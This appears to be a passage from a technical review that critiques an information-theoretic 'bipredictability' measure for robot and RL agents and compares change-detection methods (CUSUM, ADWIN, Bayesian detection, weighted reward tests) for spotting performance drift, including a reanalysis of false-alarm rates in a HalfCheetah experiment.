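The theory paper attributes the cost to the freedom that actions add, which makes the ceiling unattainable in practice. *The Informational Cost of Agency* attributes it to actions depending on observations, which it describes as using up part of the uncertainty budget before any outcome occurs. The two explanations imply different results for an agent that acts at random.

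### A lower ceiling for any loop with actions

A simpler explanation follows from the definition, although neither paper gives it. In a steady loop, the outcome of one step is the observation of the next, so H(S') equals H(S) over a long enough stretch. Since MI(S,A;S') can't exceed H(S'),

P ≤ H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)] = 1 / [2 + H(A)/H(S)]

| H(A)/H(S) | Highest possible P in a steady loop |
|---|---|
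| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 |

When actions and observations have equal entropy, P can be at most 1/3, whether or not the agent responds to anything. P alone therefore doesn't show whether the HalfCheetah value comes from actions about as varied as the observations, with almost perfectly predictable outcomes, or from less varied actions with less predictable outcomes. Either could produce it.

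The pendulum has no action, so its formula is MI(S;S') divided by H(S) + H(S'), and its ceiling is 0.5. Its value is therefore not directly comparable with HalfCheetah's. Adding a column of random "actions" to the pendulum's log, unrelated to its motion and with the same entropy as its state, would leave the numerator unchanged and increase the denominator by half. P would fall from 0.476 to about 0.32, close to the HalfCheetah value, although the pendulum would be no more of an agent than before. The last two rows of the arm table show the same effect. The movement is identical, but P is 0.50 without the commands in the log and 0.33 with them. A fairer comparison would report MI(S;S') / [H(S) + H(S')] for HalfCheetah as well.

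There is a valid inequality behind the claim about dependence. Writing C for the denominator of P, and using H(S,A) = H(S) + H(A) − MI(S;A), the two limits on the numerator give

P ≤ 1/2 − MI(S;A)/(2C)

Any dependence of action on observation therefore keeps P below 0.5. In a steady loop, though, the variety of the actions already lowers the ceiling by at least as much as the dependence does. The steady-loop ceiling can be written in the same form, as 1/2 − H(A)/(2C), and MI(S;A) is never larger than H(A). The arm with random commands and the arm that always goes to the other side both have a P of 1/3.

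When the outcome is a different kind of record from the observation, acting on observations can itself lower P. Suppose a sorting arm receives red and blue parts in random order and drops each into a left or right bin, and a camera then records both the colour and the bin. If the arm chooses bins at random, H(S) and H(A) are 1 bit each, the outcome has 2 bits, all of them predictable, and P is 2/4 = 0.5. If it puts every red part on the left and every blue part on the right, the outcome has only 1 bit and P falls to 1/3, even though the arm is now sorting correctly. HalfCheetah differs because its outcome at one step is its observation at the next.

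The pendulum's high P also depends on how often it was sampled. Without actions, P in a steady loop is 1/2 − H(S'|S)/(2H(S)). In the first batch, the mean forward uncertainty, H(S'|S), was 0.173 bits and P was 0.476, which implies an H(S) of about 3.6 bits, equivalent to about 12 equally likely cells. A millisecond after one sample, the pendulum is usually still in the same cell, so its next state is easy to predict. P would approach 0.5 for almost anything that moves smoothly if it were sampled fast enough.

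Hafez and colleagues also report that P did not fall as the pendulum's motion became more chaotic. They measured chaos with the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, which averaged −6.6 in one batch and −8.6 in the other. A negative exponent normally means nearby trajectories converge, so it's unclear how much chaos the test included.

### How a 300-step window can produce 1/3

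Short windows offer another route to the same number. Suppose every observation symbol in a 300-step window is different, and so is every action symbol. Every entropy, joint ones included, is then at its maximum of log₂ 300, or about 8.23 bits, so

MI(S,A;S') = 8.23 + 8.23 − 8.23 = 8.23 bits

P = 8.23 / (3 × 8.23) = 1/3

The result is exactly 1/3 whatever the agent does. Three columns of random numbers with enough digits would give the same value.

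The HalfCheetah windows can't have been fully saturated in this way, because full saturation also gives a ΔH of zero, and the reported value is −0.56. Some observation symbols must have repeated, but partial saturation can still make P misleading. If no observation-action pair recurs within the window, the estimated forward uncertainty is zero even if the environment is very noisy. P then equals 1/(2 + H(A)/H(S')), which depends only on how often symbols repeat and doesn't measure prediction.

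Pairs could easily be that rare. HalfCheetah has 17 observation variables and 6 action variables. With three bins per variable, combining all body parts gives about 129 million possible observation symbols and 729 possible action symbols, while treating each part separately gives far fewer. Hafez and colleagues state that estimates from 300 samples remain reliable, but they don't report how many symbols repeat, so the degree of saturation is unknown.

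Two checks could be run on the existing logs. The first is to shuffle the outcomes within each window and recompute P. If the shuffled windows also gave about 0.33, the value would not depend on the link between actions and outcomes. The second is to recompute P over a longer window. Each evaluation began with 14 normal episodes of 1,000 steps, and pairs are much more likely to recur over those 14,000 steps.

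A monitor might still work with saturated windows, because a fault that changes how often actions repeat would move P away from its baseline. The detection rates that Hafez and colleagues report for HalfCheetah depend on such changes, not on the interpretation of 1/3.

### What ΔH measures

Forward uncertainty is H(S') − MI(S,A;S'), and backward uncertainty is H(S,A) − MI(S,A;S'). When one is subtracted from the other, the mutual information cancels:

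ΔH = H(S') − H(S,A)

So ΔH contains no information about how well actions predict outcomes. An analyst could compute it from a log in which someone had scrambled the order of the outcomes. In a steady loop, where H(S') equals H(S), it simplifies further:

ΔH = H(S) − H(S,A) = −H(A|S)

This identity is also derived from the definitions and is not a result from either paper. It means ΔH mainly reflects how variable the action is for a given observation. This holds for short windows too, even while the agent is drifting, because within one episode the observations and outcomes in a 300-step window are the same series shifted by one step. They differ in only one entry, so their entropies can differ by at most about 0.03 bits.

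By this identity, the HalfCheetah value of −0.56 means that about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the action remained once the binned observation was known, equivalent to about 1.5 equally likely actions. Some of this uncertainty comes from randomness in the policies, and some may come from the binning, since two observations in the same wide bin can lead to different actions. The true uncertainty may be larger, because counts from short windows understate it.

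The identity also explains why the pendulum's ΔH is near zero. With no action, ΔH is H(S') − H(S), the difference between the entropies of a series and the same series shifted by one step. Hafez and colleagues present this as a confirmed prediction about passive physical systems, but ΔH would also be near zero for a series of coin tosses.

The sign of ΔH carries no information in a steady loop either, because H(A|S) can't be negative and so ΔH can't be positive. Hafez and colleagues interpret the negative sign in opposite ways in the two papers. In the theory paper, they take it to mean that backward uncertainty exceeds forward uncertainty, which follows from the definition. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, they take it to mean that forward uncertainty is greater, which contradicts that paper's own definition. They argue there that committed actions constrain backward inference more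 strongly than a random environment constrains forward prediction.

In a steady loop, backward uncertainty equals forward uncertainty plus H(A|S). Anything that makes outcomes harder to predict therefore raises both uncertainties by the same amount, unless it also changes how variable the actions are. In the arm table, when the arm started ending up on the wrong side 10% of the time, both rose by 0.47 bits and ΔH stayed at −1.

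This affects the theory paper's definition of agency, which has three conditions. The action must not be fully determined by the observation, so H(A|S) > 0. The action must change what happens next, so MI(A;S'|S) > 0. ΔH must also be nonzero, which in a steady loop is the same as the first condition. An arm that follows random commands meets all three, but an arm that reliably chooses the best action for each observation does not count as an agent because it fails the first.

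### How the authors answer questions about bins and bounds

Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that the numerator of P can never be as large as the denominator. They describe P as the yield from the total information capacity in use, not as a measure of how close a loop is to perfect coupling. This definition is consistent, but it makes P less useful for comparing systems, because two loops with perfectly predictable outcomes can have different values of P if one has more varied actions.

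The pendulum's value differed by only 0.003 between two settings, one with finer bins and longer windows and the other with coarser bins and shorter windows. This is good evidence that the value doesn't depend much on these choices. There is no such check for HalfCheetah.

They also argue that dividing by the whole budget keeps P meaningful when the scope of the interaction changes, for example when an agent gains new observations or actions. The arm table is a counterexample, since just adding the commands to the log changed P from 0.50 to 0.33. An engineer who adds a sensor or actuator would therefore need a new baseline.

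Hafez and colleagues' broadest argument is that very different kinds of agents have values near 1/3. They cite measurements on language-model dialogue, vision networks and HalfCheetah, and conclude that P captures a structural property of the interaction itself. The agreement is less striking because equal entropies with predictable outcomes also push P towards 1/3, as do samples too short for symbols to repeat. Ruling out these explanations would require the separate entropies for each measurement and a comparison with shuffled data.

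### Comparison with empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's influence on its environment. Hafez and colleagues describe it as the channel capacity from action to next observation, given the current one. Channel capacity is the most information the actions could carry under any choice of action probabilities, whereas P uses the actions the agent actually took. The obedient arm has an empowerment of 1 bit from either side of the bench, whatever its policy, because it could always choose where to end up. The realized value, MI(A;S'|S), is 1 bit under random commands and zero if the arm always goes to the other side, because the current observation then determines the action.

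Hafez and colleagues say that empowerment serves mainly as a training signal, while P is for monitoring and has a fixed upper limit. (With a finite set of actions, empowerment also has an upper limit, the logarithm of the number of actions.) In the theory paper, they add that empowerment measures influence in one direction and P measures coupling in both. But mutual information is symmetric, so the numerator of P is no more directional than MI(A;S'|S), which weakens the contrast.

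The more practical difference for monitoring is that P also counts what the current observation alone predicts about the next one. In the arm with unplugged motors, S' equals S, so P stays at its steady-loop ceiling even though MI(A;S'|S) is zero.

### Independent tests

The published measurements of P come from Hafez, Nazeri and Reid, who work at the company Semarx Research, and their co-authors. There seems to be no independent replication or detailed critique so far. Sciety, which collects reviews of preprints, listed no reviews of the theory paper in April 2026.

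Some outside work cites the idea. *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment*, an online essay by an unaffiliated author, argues that agency requires lasting mutual uncertainty between an agent and its environment. It presents the ceiling and the cost of agency as support reached from a different starting point, but tests neither. The preprint behind the essay, *Agency Requires Mutual Surprisal*, cites both papers, and its abstract mentions no new measurements of P.

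## Deciding that a measured series has changed

Reward, mutual information and bipredictability all fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. An alarm rule has to separate this fluctuation from drift. The same rules work for all three, so a fair comparison between reward and an information measure has to use equally good rules for both.

### Baselines and fixed limits

The simplest rule has four steps:

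1. Record baseline readings while the agent is known to work normally.
2. Calculate their mean m and standard deviation s.
3. Convert each new reading x to its distance from the mean in standard deviations, z = (x − m)/s.
4. Raise an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3.

If readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits by chance. The average number of readings between false alarms, called the average run length, is then about 370. A monitor that takes one reading a minute would raise about four false alarms a day.

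Wider limits give fewer false alarms. If only a rise matters, a limit of 3.72 standard deviations gives one false alarm every 10,000 readings on average. It catches a sudden rise of 3 standard deviations after about four readings, but a rise of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 1,560. The rule tests each reading separately, so a long series of slightly high readings doesn't trigger an alarm unless one of them crosses the limit.

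### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does add them up. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, give its update formula as

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln[g(x_n)/f(x_n)]), with W_0 = 0

Here f is the probability density of readings before the change and g the density after it. The logarithm is positive when the new reading fits g better than f. For normal readings whose mean rises by θ standard deviations, it equals θ(z − θ/2). With θ = 1, the procedure is:

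1. Start with W = 0.
2. For each new reading, add z − 0.5 to W.
3. If W is now negative, set it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose five readings have z values of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6. W is then 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. None of the readings is near a three-standard-deviation limit, but W has started to climb. While nothing has changed, W tends to fall by 0.5 per reading until it reaches zero. After the mean rises by 1 standard deviation, W gains 0.5 per reading on average. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the series changes at reading 200 and an alarm with a threshold of 10 goes off at reading 212.

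The engineer has to choose θ in advance, usually as the smallest shift worth catching. Replacing z with −z in the sum detects a fall, and running both sums detects shifts in either direction.

Moustakides and colleagues compared the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, with CUSUM, which uses only the starting time with the strongest evidence. For a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and an average run length of 10,000, the worst-case delay was 48.6 readings for CUSUM and 52.3 for Shiryaev–Roberts. When the change came long after monitoring began, Shiryaev–Roberts was slightly faster, with a delay of 44.9 readings against 45.5. Choosing a suitable θ and threshold matters much more than choosing between the two procedures.

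### The shortest possible delay

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. From the distribution g after a change to the distribution f before it, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = average of ln[g(x)/f(x)], for readings x drawn from g

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes. It is also the average amount that CUSUM's sum gains per reading after the change. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average run length grows in proportion to e^b for a threshold b, and the delay is about b/D. Combining the two gives the classical result:

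delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D(g‖f)

Lorden proved in 1971 that this is the best achievable rate as the average run length grows. His criterion is the average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable moment and follows the least favourable readings. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) reports that Moustakides and Ritov later showed that CUSUM is optimal by that criterion. The proof assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the change.

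For normal readings whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, the divergence is D = θ²/2. With an average run length of 10,000, the delay is about (ln 10,000)/D = 9.21/D. This gives about 74 readings for a shift of 0.5 (D = 0.125) and about 18 for a shift of 1.0 (D = 0.5).

Moustakides and colleagues also computed the worst-case delays numerically. The last column below gives a separate calculation for the fixed limit of 3.72 standard deviations, which has the same average run length.

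| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay by the formula | CUSUM, computed | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 | 6,760 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 | 1,560 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 305 |

The formula overstates the delay, especially for small shifts, because it sets the threshold at 9.21. In the numerical results for a shift of 0.5, a threshold of 6.56 is enough for an average run length of 10,000.

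By the formula, halving the shift quadruples the delay, but making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 18 readings to the delay at a shift of 0.5 and 5 at a shift of 1.0. If readings are independent, an operator can therefore avoid most false alarms without adding much delay.

Drift can change the spread of a series as well as its mean. An increase in spread is easier to detect than a decrease by the same factor, because the divergence D is larger. If the standard deviation of a normal series doubles, D is 0.81 and the formula gives a delay of about 11 readings. If it halves, D is 0.32 and the delay is about 29 readings.

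The formula also gives a way to compare an early-warning measure with reward. Both monitors are set to the same number of false alarms per hour, and the two are then compared by their divergence per hour of operation.

### Adaptive windows and Bayesian detection

CUSUM needs a baseline distribution and an expected shift. ADWIN, the adaptive-window method, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. It keeps a window of recent readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

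1. Add the newest reading to the window.
2. For every possible cut, compare the average of the n₀ older readings with the average of the n₁ newer ones.
3. If the averages differ by at least ε, raise an alarm and drop the oldest readings.
4. Repeat until no cut shows such a difference.

The limit for each cut is

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The probability of a false alarm at each step is at most δ. While the data are stable, the window grows and smaller differences become detectable. After a change, the window shrinks to the recent data. ADWIN2 is a version that uses less time and memory.

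Suppose an arm has succeeded in 95% of 1,000 episodes and its success rate then drops to 75%. With δ = 0.0001 and averages that match the true rates, ADWIN's formula implies an alarm about 285 episodes after the drop. The classical delay formula gives about 41 episodes for a CUSUM designed for those two rates. Much of the gap is because ADWIN's limit holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, which makes it cautious.

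Slow wear is harder to detect. If the success rate falls by 0.01 percentage points per episode from the start of the window, ADWIN's limit allows up to about 2,450 episodes to pass before the alarm. By then the rate has dropped by nearly 25 percentage points.

Bayesian online change-point detection calculates the probability of a change instead of comparing a statistic with a fixed limit. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), by Adams and MacKay, tracks the probability of every possible time since the last change. At each reading, that time either grows by one or returns to zero. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) makes the common assumption that a change is equally likely at every step. The algorithm weights each possibility by how well it predicted the new reading, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.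 An operator might set an alarm for when the probability of a recent change passes 90%.

*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the method to a stream of rewards and notes that the memory it needs grows with every step. The probabilities it assigns to a change depend on the assumed model of the data, so a 90% threshold doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

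The expected type of drift should guide the choice of method:

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Large, sudden jumps | Very slow for small shifts |
| CUSUM | Sudden shifts of small or moderate size; gradual drift, if the baseline stays fixed | Needs an expected shift and an accurate baseline |
| ADWIN | Sudden shifts of unknown size | Late for slow drift |
| Bayesian detection | Sudden changes between stable periods | Treats gradual drift as a series of jumps |

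CUSUM can detect slow wear because its sum starts to climb, on average, once the total shift from the fixed baseline passes θ/2.

Some detectors use individual errors, which for the gripper could be slips. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* recommends the Drift Detection Method (DDM) for sudden drift and its variant EDDM for gradual drift at a moderate pace. DDM tracks the number of errors, while EDDM tracks the distance between one error and the next. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the mean distance and divides the sum by its highest value so far. A ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning, and a ratio below 0.90 triggers an alarm. According to the survey, EDDM is sensitive to noise and therefore prone to false alarms.

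Most of these methods show only that a series changed. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical drift detectors don't identify which part of a system the drift came from.

### How false alarms multiply

All the run lengths above assume independent readings and a perfectly known baseline. Monitoring an agent usually breaks both assumptions.

Overlapping windows are one cause of correlation between readings. The HalfCheetah monitor of Hafez and colleagues takes a reading every 50 steps from a window of 300, so successive readings share five-sixths of their data. If each reading were the average of 300 independent steps, the sum of 12 successive readings would have a standard deviation 7.8 times that of a single reading, compared with 3.5 times for 12 independent readings. A CUSUM with θ = 1 and a threshold of 7.36 has an average run length of 10,000 when readings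 are independent. With this overlap, chance sequences of 12 high readings would be enough to cut the average run length to less than about 300. A fixed limit is less affected because overlap doesn't make a single reading more likely to cross it, although the false alarms do arrive in clusters.

Extra channels add further chances of a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor give the formula for k independent tests, each with a false-alarm probability α:

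probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)^k

Monitoring four independent channels with three-standard-deviation limits reduces the average run length before a false alarm from 370 readings to 93. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests k, which keeps the total false-alarm rate below the intended level. But when tests share data, their false alarms tend to coincide, and Greenberg and Mannor describe the correction as extremely conservative. Limits that are stricter than necessary delay the detection of real changes.

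A short baseline gives uncertain estimates of the mean and standard deviation. With 20 independent readings, the estimated mean is typically off by 1/√20, or about 0.22, standard deviations. Averaged over possible baselines, the errors in both estimates raise the false-alarm probability of the three-standard-deviation rule from 0.27% to about 0.9%.

CUSUM is more vulnerable to an error in the estimated mean because it adds that error to its sum at every step. If the estimate is 0.22 standard deviations too low, the average run length of the CUSUM in the example falls from 10,000 to about 700. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the average run length rises above 200,000 and real drift takes longer to detect. With the overlap described above, it would take about 120 readings to estimate the mean as accurately as 20 independent ones would.

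One remedy is to include the dependence in the CUSUM formula. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) does this for autocorrelated data, in which each reading is related to earlier ones, and gives thresholds for average run lengths from 50 to 10,000. This approach requires a good model of the dependence, and an agent's episodes rarely follow a simple one. In HalfCheetah, the correlation between two rewards depends on when in the episode they occur and how far apart they are. The mean and variance of the reward also change during the episode, so a single mean and standard deviation can't describe every step.

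### A stronger test for falling reward

Greenberg and Mannor avoid this problem by treating each episode as a single observation with many components. Steps within an episode can depend on each other and have different distributions, as long as the episodes are independent and have the same distribution. They estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ from a set of reference episodes. Σ contains the variance of the reward at each step and the covariance between the rewards at each pair of steps.

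Their main test replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum:

s = W · X, with W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

X is the list of rewards and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. If the steps are uncorrelated, each step's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its reward. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps, with reward variances of 1 and 100, and drift lowers both rewards by the same amount d. The plain sum falls by 2d, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is about 0.2d standard deviations. The weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.01, falls by 1.01d and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the same drift is about five times as large relative to the noise. The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to show the drift as clearly.

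Greenberg and Mannor prove that if rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and drift lowers the reward at every step equally, no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects the drift more often than their weighted test. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the weighted test is still at least as powerful as a test on the plain mean, given enough episodes. It can also run mid-episode, using the steps completed so far.

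Greenberg and Mannor built a second test for drift that affects only part of an episode. It subtracts the expected rewards from the observed ones, multiplies the differences by Σ⁻¹, and adds up only the lowest 90% of the resulting values. A third, mixed test runs the second test alongside the plain mean and Hotelling's test, a standard test for any change in a set of means.

#### How they set the threshold

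The monitor repeats its test many times per episode, each time using both a short window of recent episodes and a longer one. The short window detects large drops quickly, while the long one contains enough data to detect small ones. In HalfCheetah, this produces 4,000 test results over 50 episodes. A Bonferroni correction for a total false-alarm probability of 5% would limit each test's false-alarm probability to 0.00125%.

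Greenberg and Mannor instead use the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from existing data. Their calibration has five steps:

1. Draw whole episodes at random, with replacement, from the unperturbed reference set, and join them into one long run.
2. Apply every test at every test point and for both lookbacks, exactly as in deployment.
3. Record the smallest p-value in the run. The p-value of a test result is the probability that normal episodes would give a result at least as bad.
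4. Repeat many times.
5. Set the alarm limit at the value that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of the runs.

Using whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one, and the simulated tests overlap in the same way as the real ones. The limit therefore accounts for repeated and dependent tests without a formula for the dependence.

#### What the experiments found

The experiments used trained, frozen agents in three simulated tasks:

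| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Length of monitoring run, in episodes | Lookbacks, in episodes | Tests per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 and 50 | 40 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 | 10 |

Greenberg and Mannor altered each task in several ways, for example by raising the cost of control, changing gravity or mass, or adding noise to the actions. They did 100 monitoring runs for each alteration. In unaltered tasks, every test had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5% per run, although the rewards were far from independent or normally distributed.

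In every run, the new tests detected increased control costs in all three tasks and added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test rarely detected these changes. In Pendulum, the plain mean never detected an increase in control cost, even when the cost was three times its normal level. Reward variance there differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few noisy steps dominate the total.

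In HalfCheetah, where later steps are noisier, the standard tests sometimes worked better on the first 100 steps than on ten full episodes. The short lookback was enough to detect a 30% increase in control cost, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

The weighting can also make the main test miss a deterioration, as it did with a longer pole in Pendulum, where some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. The mixed test gave reasonable results in every altered task, with only a small loss of power elsewhere. With a shorter pole, the new tests detected the change even though the average reward had risen. A reward-based monitor can therefore raise an alarm before total reward falls, which is the advantage claimed for information measures.

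Two features of the experiments favour the new tests. First, CUSUM used rewards scaled by the standard deviation of each step, with 0.5 subtracted each time as in the example above. This setting suits a shift of 1 standard deviation at every step. A CUSUM on the weighted score of each episode, designed for a smaller shift, might have done much better. Second, the control-cost cases changed only the reward formula. A frozen policy would move exactly as before, so the joint distribution of S, A and S' would stay the same and no measure based on it could detect the change. These cases show how to use rewards more effectively to detect changes, but not how a reward test compares with an information measure when the robot itself wears out.

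Calibration took about 30 minutes on one processor core for each combination of task and test, and it runs only once, before deployment. The need for reference data is a greater constraint. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough to control false alarms reliably, and 3,000 gave nearly the same results as 10,000. With 100 episodes, some of the weights were noisy. Greenberg and Mannor average the HalfCheetah rewards in blocks of 25 steps, which gives 40 values per episode. A 40-by-40 covariance matrix estimated from 40 or fewer episodes has no inverse, so the weights can't be calculated without further assumptions.

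### Calibrating other measures

Greenberg and Mannor say their method works for any signal that comes in episodes. Mutual information and bipredictability qualify if the engineer has enough logged normal episodes. Each simulated run would use the same overlapping windows and channels as the real monitor, and the engineer would record the run's most extreme reading across all channels. If 5% of the simulated runs exceed a given limit, the whole monitor would have about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at that limit over a run of the same length.

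Greenberg and Mannor compare every simulated run with the same large reference set, so their simulations leave out the error from estimating a baseline on few episodes. If the deployed monitor will estimate its mean and standard deviation from 14 episodes, each simulated run should draw its own 14 episodes, estimate both values, and then apply the alarm rule to further episodes. The resulting limit is wider because it allows for baselines that happen to be too high or too low.

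These extra draws must come from a larger pool than the 14 episodes. Resampling can't supply conditions that never occurred in the recorded episodes, so a limit computed from a small pool is uncertain.

The method also assumes that episodes are independent. In an unheated workshop, all the episodes on a cold morning may have slightly lower readings. Random draws would mix them with warm-day episodes, so the simulated runs would fluctuate less than the real ones. The limit would then be too tight, and the next cold morning could set off the alarm. Resampling whole days instead of single episodes keeps this variation in the calibration, but requires logs from many days.

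## Whether information measures warn earlier than reward

The main evidence that information measures warn earlier than reward is an experiment in *The Informational Cost of Agency* on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The information monitor detected about twice as many changes as a reward monitor and detected them about four times as fast. But the experiment did not measure either monitor's false alarm rate, and some of the information monitor's advantage comes from watching four series instead of one.

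### The HalfCheetah experiment

Hafez and colleagues tested their monitor on the same 21 frozen agents that gave the normal P of 0.33. The SAC agents were better runners, with returns of about 10,000 to 17,000 per episode against 6,000 to 8,000 for PPO. Each trial lasted 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The first 14 episodes were normal, and one of eight perturbations began at episode 15 and stayed until the end:

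| Perturbation | Levels tested |
|---|---|
| Random noise on the actions | 1%, 3%, 4% |
| Random noise on the observations | 1%, 3% |
| Force on the torso | 5 newtons, 10 newtons |
| Stronger gravity | 110% of normal |

Every agent went through all eight, which makes 168 trials.

Every 50 steps, Hafez and colleagues computed four channels from the latest 300 steps, using three bins per variable: P, forward uncertainty, backward uncertainty and ΔH. They calculated each channel's mean and standard deviation from the 14 normal episodes. A trial counted as detected if any channel was more than three standard deviations from its mean in any window after the perturbation began. For the reward monitor, they averaged the reward over the same windows and applied the same three-standard-deviation limit.

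| Measure | Trials detected | Median delay, windows | Median delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four channels | 89.3% | 42 | 2,100 |
| P | 73.2% | 74 | 3,700 |
| Forward uncertainty | 70.8% | 69 | 3,450 |
| Backward uncertainty | 69.6% | 75 | 3,750 |
| ΔH | 69.0% | 67 | 3,350 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 | 9,200 |

A new window starts every 50 steps, so the median delay was 2.1 episodes for the four channels together and 9.2 episodes for reward.

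These medians can only cover the trials that each monitor detected, because the reward monitor missed more than half of the 168 trials and would otherwise have no finite median. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), which tests change detectors on synthetic data and corrupted images, counts a miss as an infinite delay. Counted that way, the information monitor's median would rise slightly above 42 windows and the reward monitor's would be infinite. The published medians therefore understate the reward monitor's delay more than the information monitor's.

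### How many alarms noise would produce

A monitor that raises an alarm in every trial would score 100% in this design, because every trial contains a perturbation. Hafez and colleagues report no unperturbed runs, so their paper doesn't show how many alarms were false.

The design allows a rough estimate, which is a calculation made here and not a result from the paper. After the perturbation begins, a trial has 36 episodes left, or 36,000 steps, enough for 120 windows that don't overlap. If a channel were pure Gaussian noise with a perfectly known baseline, each window would have a 0.27% chance of crossing the limit. The chance of at least one crossing is then

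one channel: 1 − 0.9973¹²⁰ ≈ 28%

four independent channels: 1 − 0.9973⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 73%

Even with nothing to detect, four independent channels would outscore one by 45 percentage points, which is also the reported difference (89.3% against 44.0%). The paper's paired t-test (t = 7.95) confirms that the difference is consistent across agents, but a comparison of four channels of noise with one would probably also have been significant.

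The four real channels aren't independent, because they all come from the same few entropies, so the true figure for four channels of noise should be below 73%. But the calculation leaves out 600 of the roughly 720 overlapping windows after the onset, and these extra chances to cross raise the figure. For a moving average of Gaussian noise, a standard approximation gives a single channel about a two-thirds chance of crossing. A baseline from 14 episodes also adds error, since it contains only about 46 non-overlapping windows.

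None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the monitor's actual false-alarm rate. Reward crossed its limit in only 44% of the perturbed trials, so at least the reward series doesn't behave like a moving average of Gaussian noise.

The timing suggests that many of the information alarms were real. Half of the 150 detections came within 42 windows, so 45% of all trials had an alarm by then. Four independent channels of noise would produce a crossing that early in about 7% of trials if only non-overlapping windows count, and in about a quarter if overlapping windows count too. Reward's median of 184 windows is less convincing, because a single channel of noise would have a median of roughly 260 to 330 windows in the trials where it crossed at all. Some of reward's 74 detections may therefore be chance crossings. If so, the 4.4-fold difference in speed is partly a comparison between real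 detections and false alarms.

Hafez and colleagues call the four channels complementary because the union detected more than any one of them. It detected 27 of the 45 trials that P alone missed. But if the other three channels were only independent noise, at least one would still cross its limit in 62% of those 45 trials, or about 28. The gain therefore doesn't show that each channel responds to a different kind of fault.

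Comparing a single information measure with reward is fairer, because each then has the same number of chances to raise an alarm. The difference is still large. Single information measures detected the perturbation in 69% to 73% of trials, against 44% for reward, with delays about 2.5 to 2.7 times shorter. This comparison still assumes that a limit of three standard deviations is equally strict for both series, which depends on how often each has extreme values in normal operation. Running each agent for 50 unperturbed episodes would show whether the limit is equally strict. This would add 21 runs to the existing 168, and the limits could then be set so that both monitors raise false alarms in, say, 5% of normal runs.

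### What a calibrated detector would gain

Hafez and colleagues also report effect sizes, which don't depend on where the limit is set. The effect size d is the change in the mean after the perturbation, divided by the standard deviation before it. For the SAC agents, the average d was 0.93 to 1.02 for the information measures and 0.60 for reward. For the PPO agents, it was about 0.5 for every measure, including reward.

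At a matched false-alarm rate, the best achievable delay is roughly proportional to 1/d². For SAC, the information measures should therefore be faster by a factor between (0.93/0.60)² and (1.02/0.60)², or about 2.4 to 2.9. For PPO, the factor is about 1. The delay formula from the previous section turns this into episodes, here with one false alarm per 10,000 non-overlapping windows:

| Agents and measure | Effect size | Delay, windows | Delay, episodes |
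|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward | 0.60 | 51 | 15 |
| SAC, information measures | 0.93 to 1.02 | 21 to 18 | 6 to 5 |
| PPO, any measure | 0.5 | 74 | 22 |

By this estimate, an information measure would warn nine or ten episodes earlier than reward with SAC and no earlier with PPO. The estimated delays are longer than the published ones because the formula is set to allow far fewer false alarms.

The estimate is crude because it relies on an average effect size, which could reflect one perturbation with a large effect and seven with almost none. The paper doesn't give effect sizes for each perturbation. The estimate also ignores changes in the spread of a series and assumes that successive readings are equally correlated in every series. Still, it is the best available guess at what remains once the false-alarm rates match.

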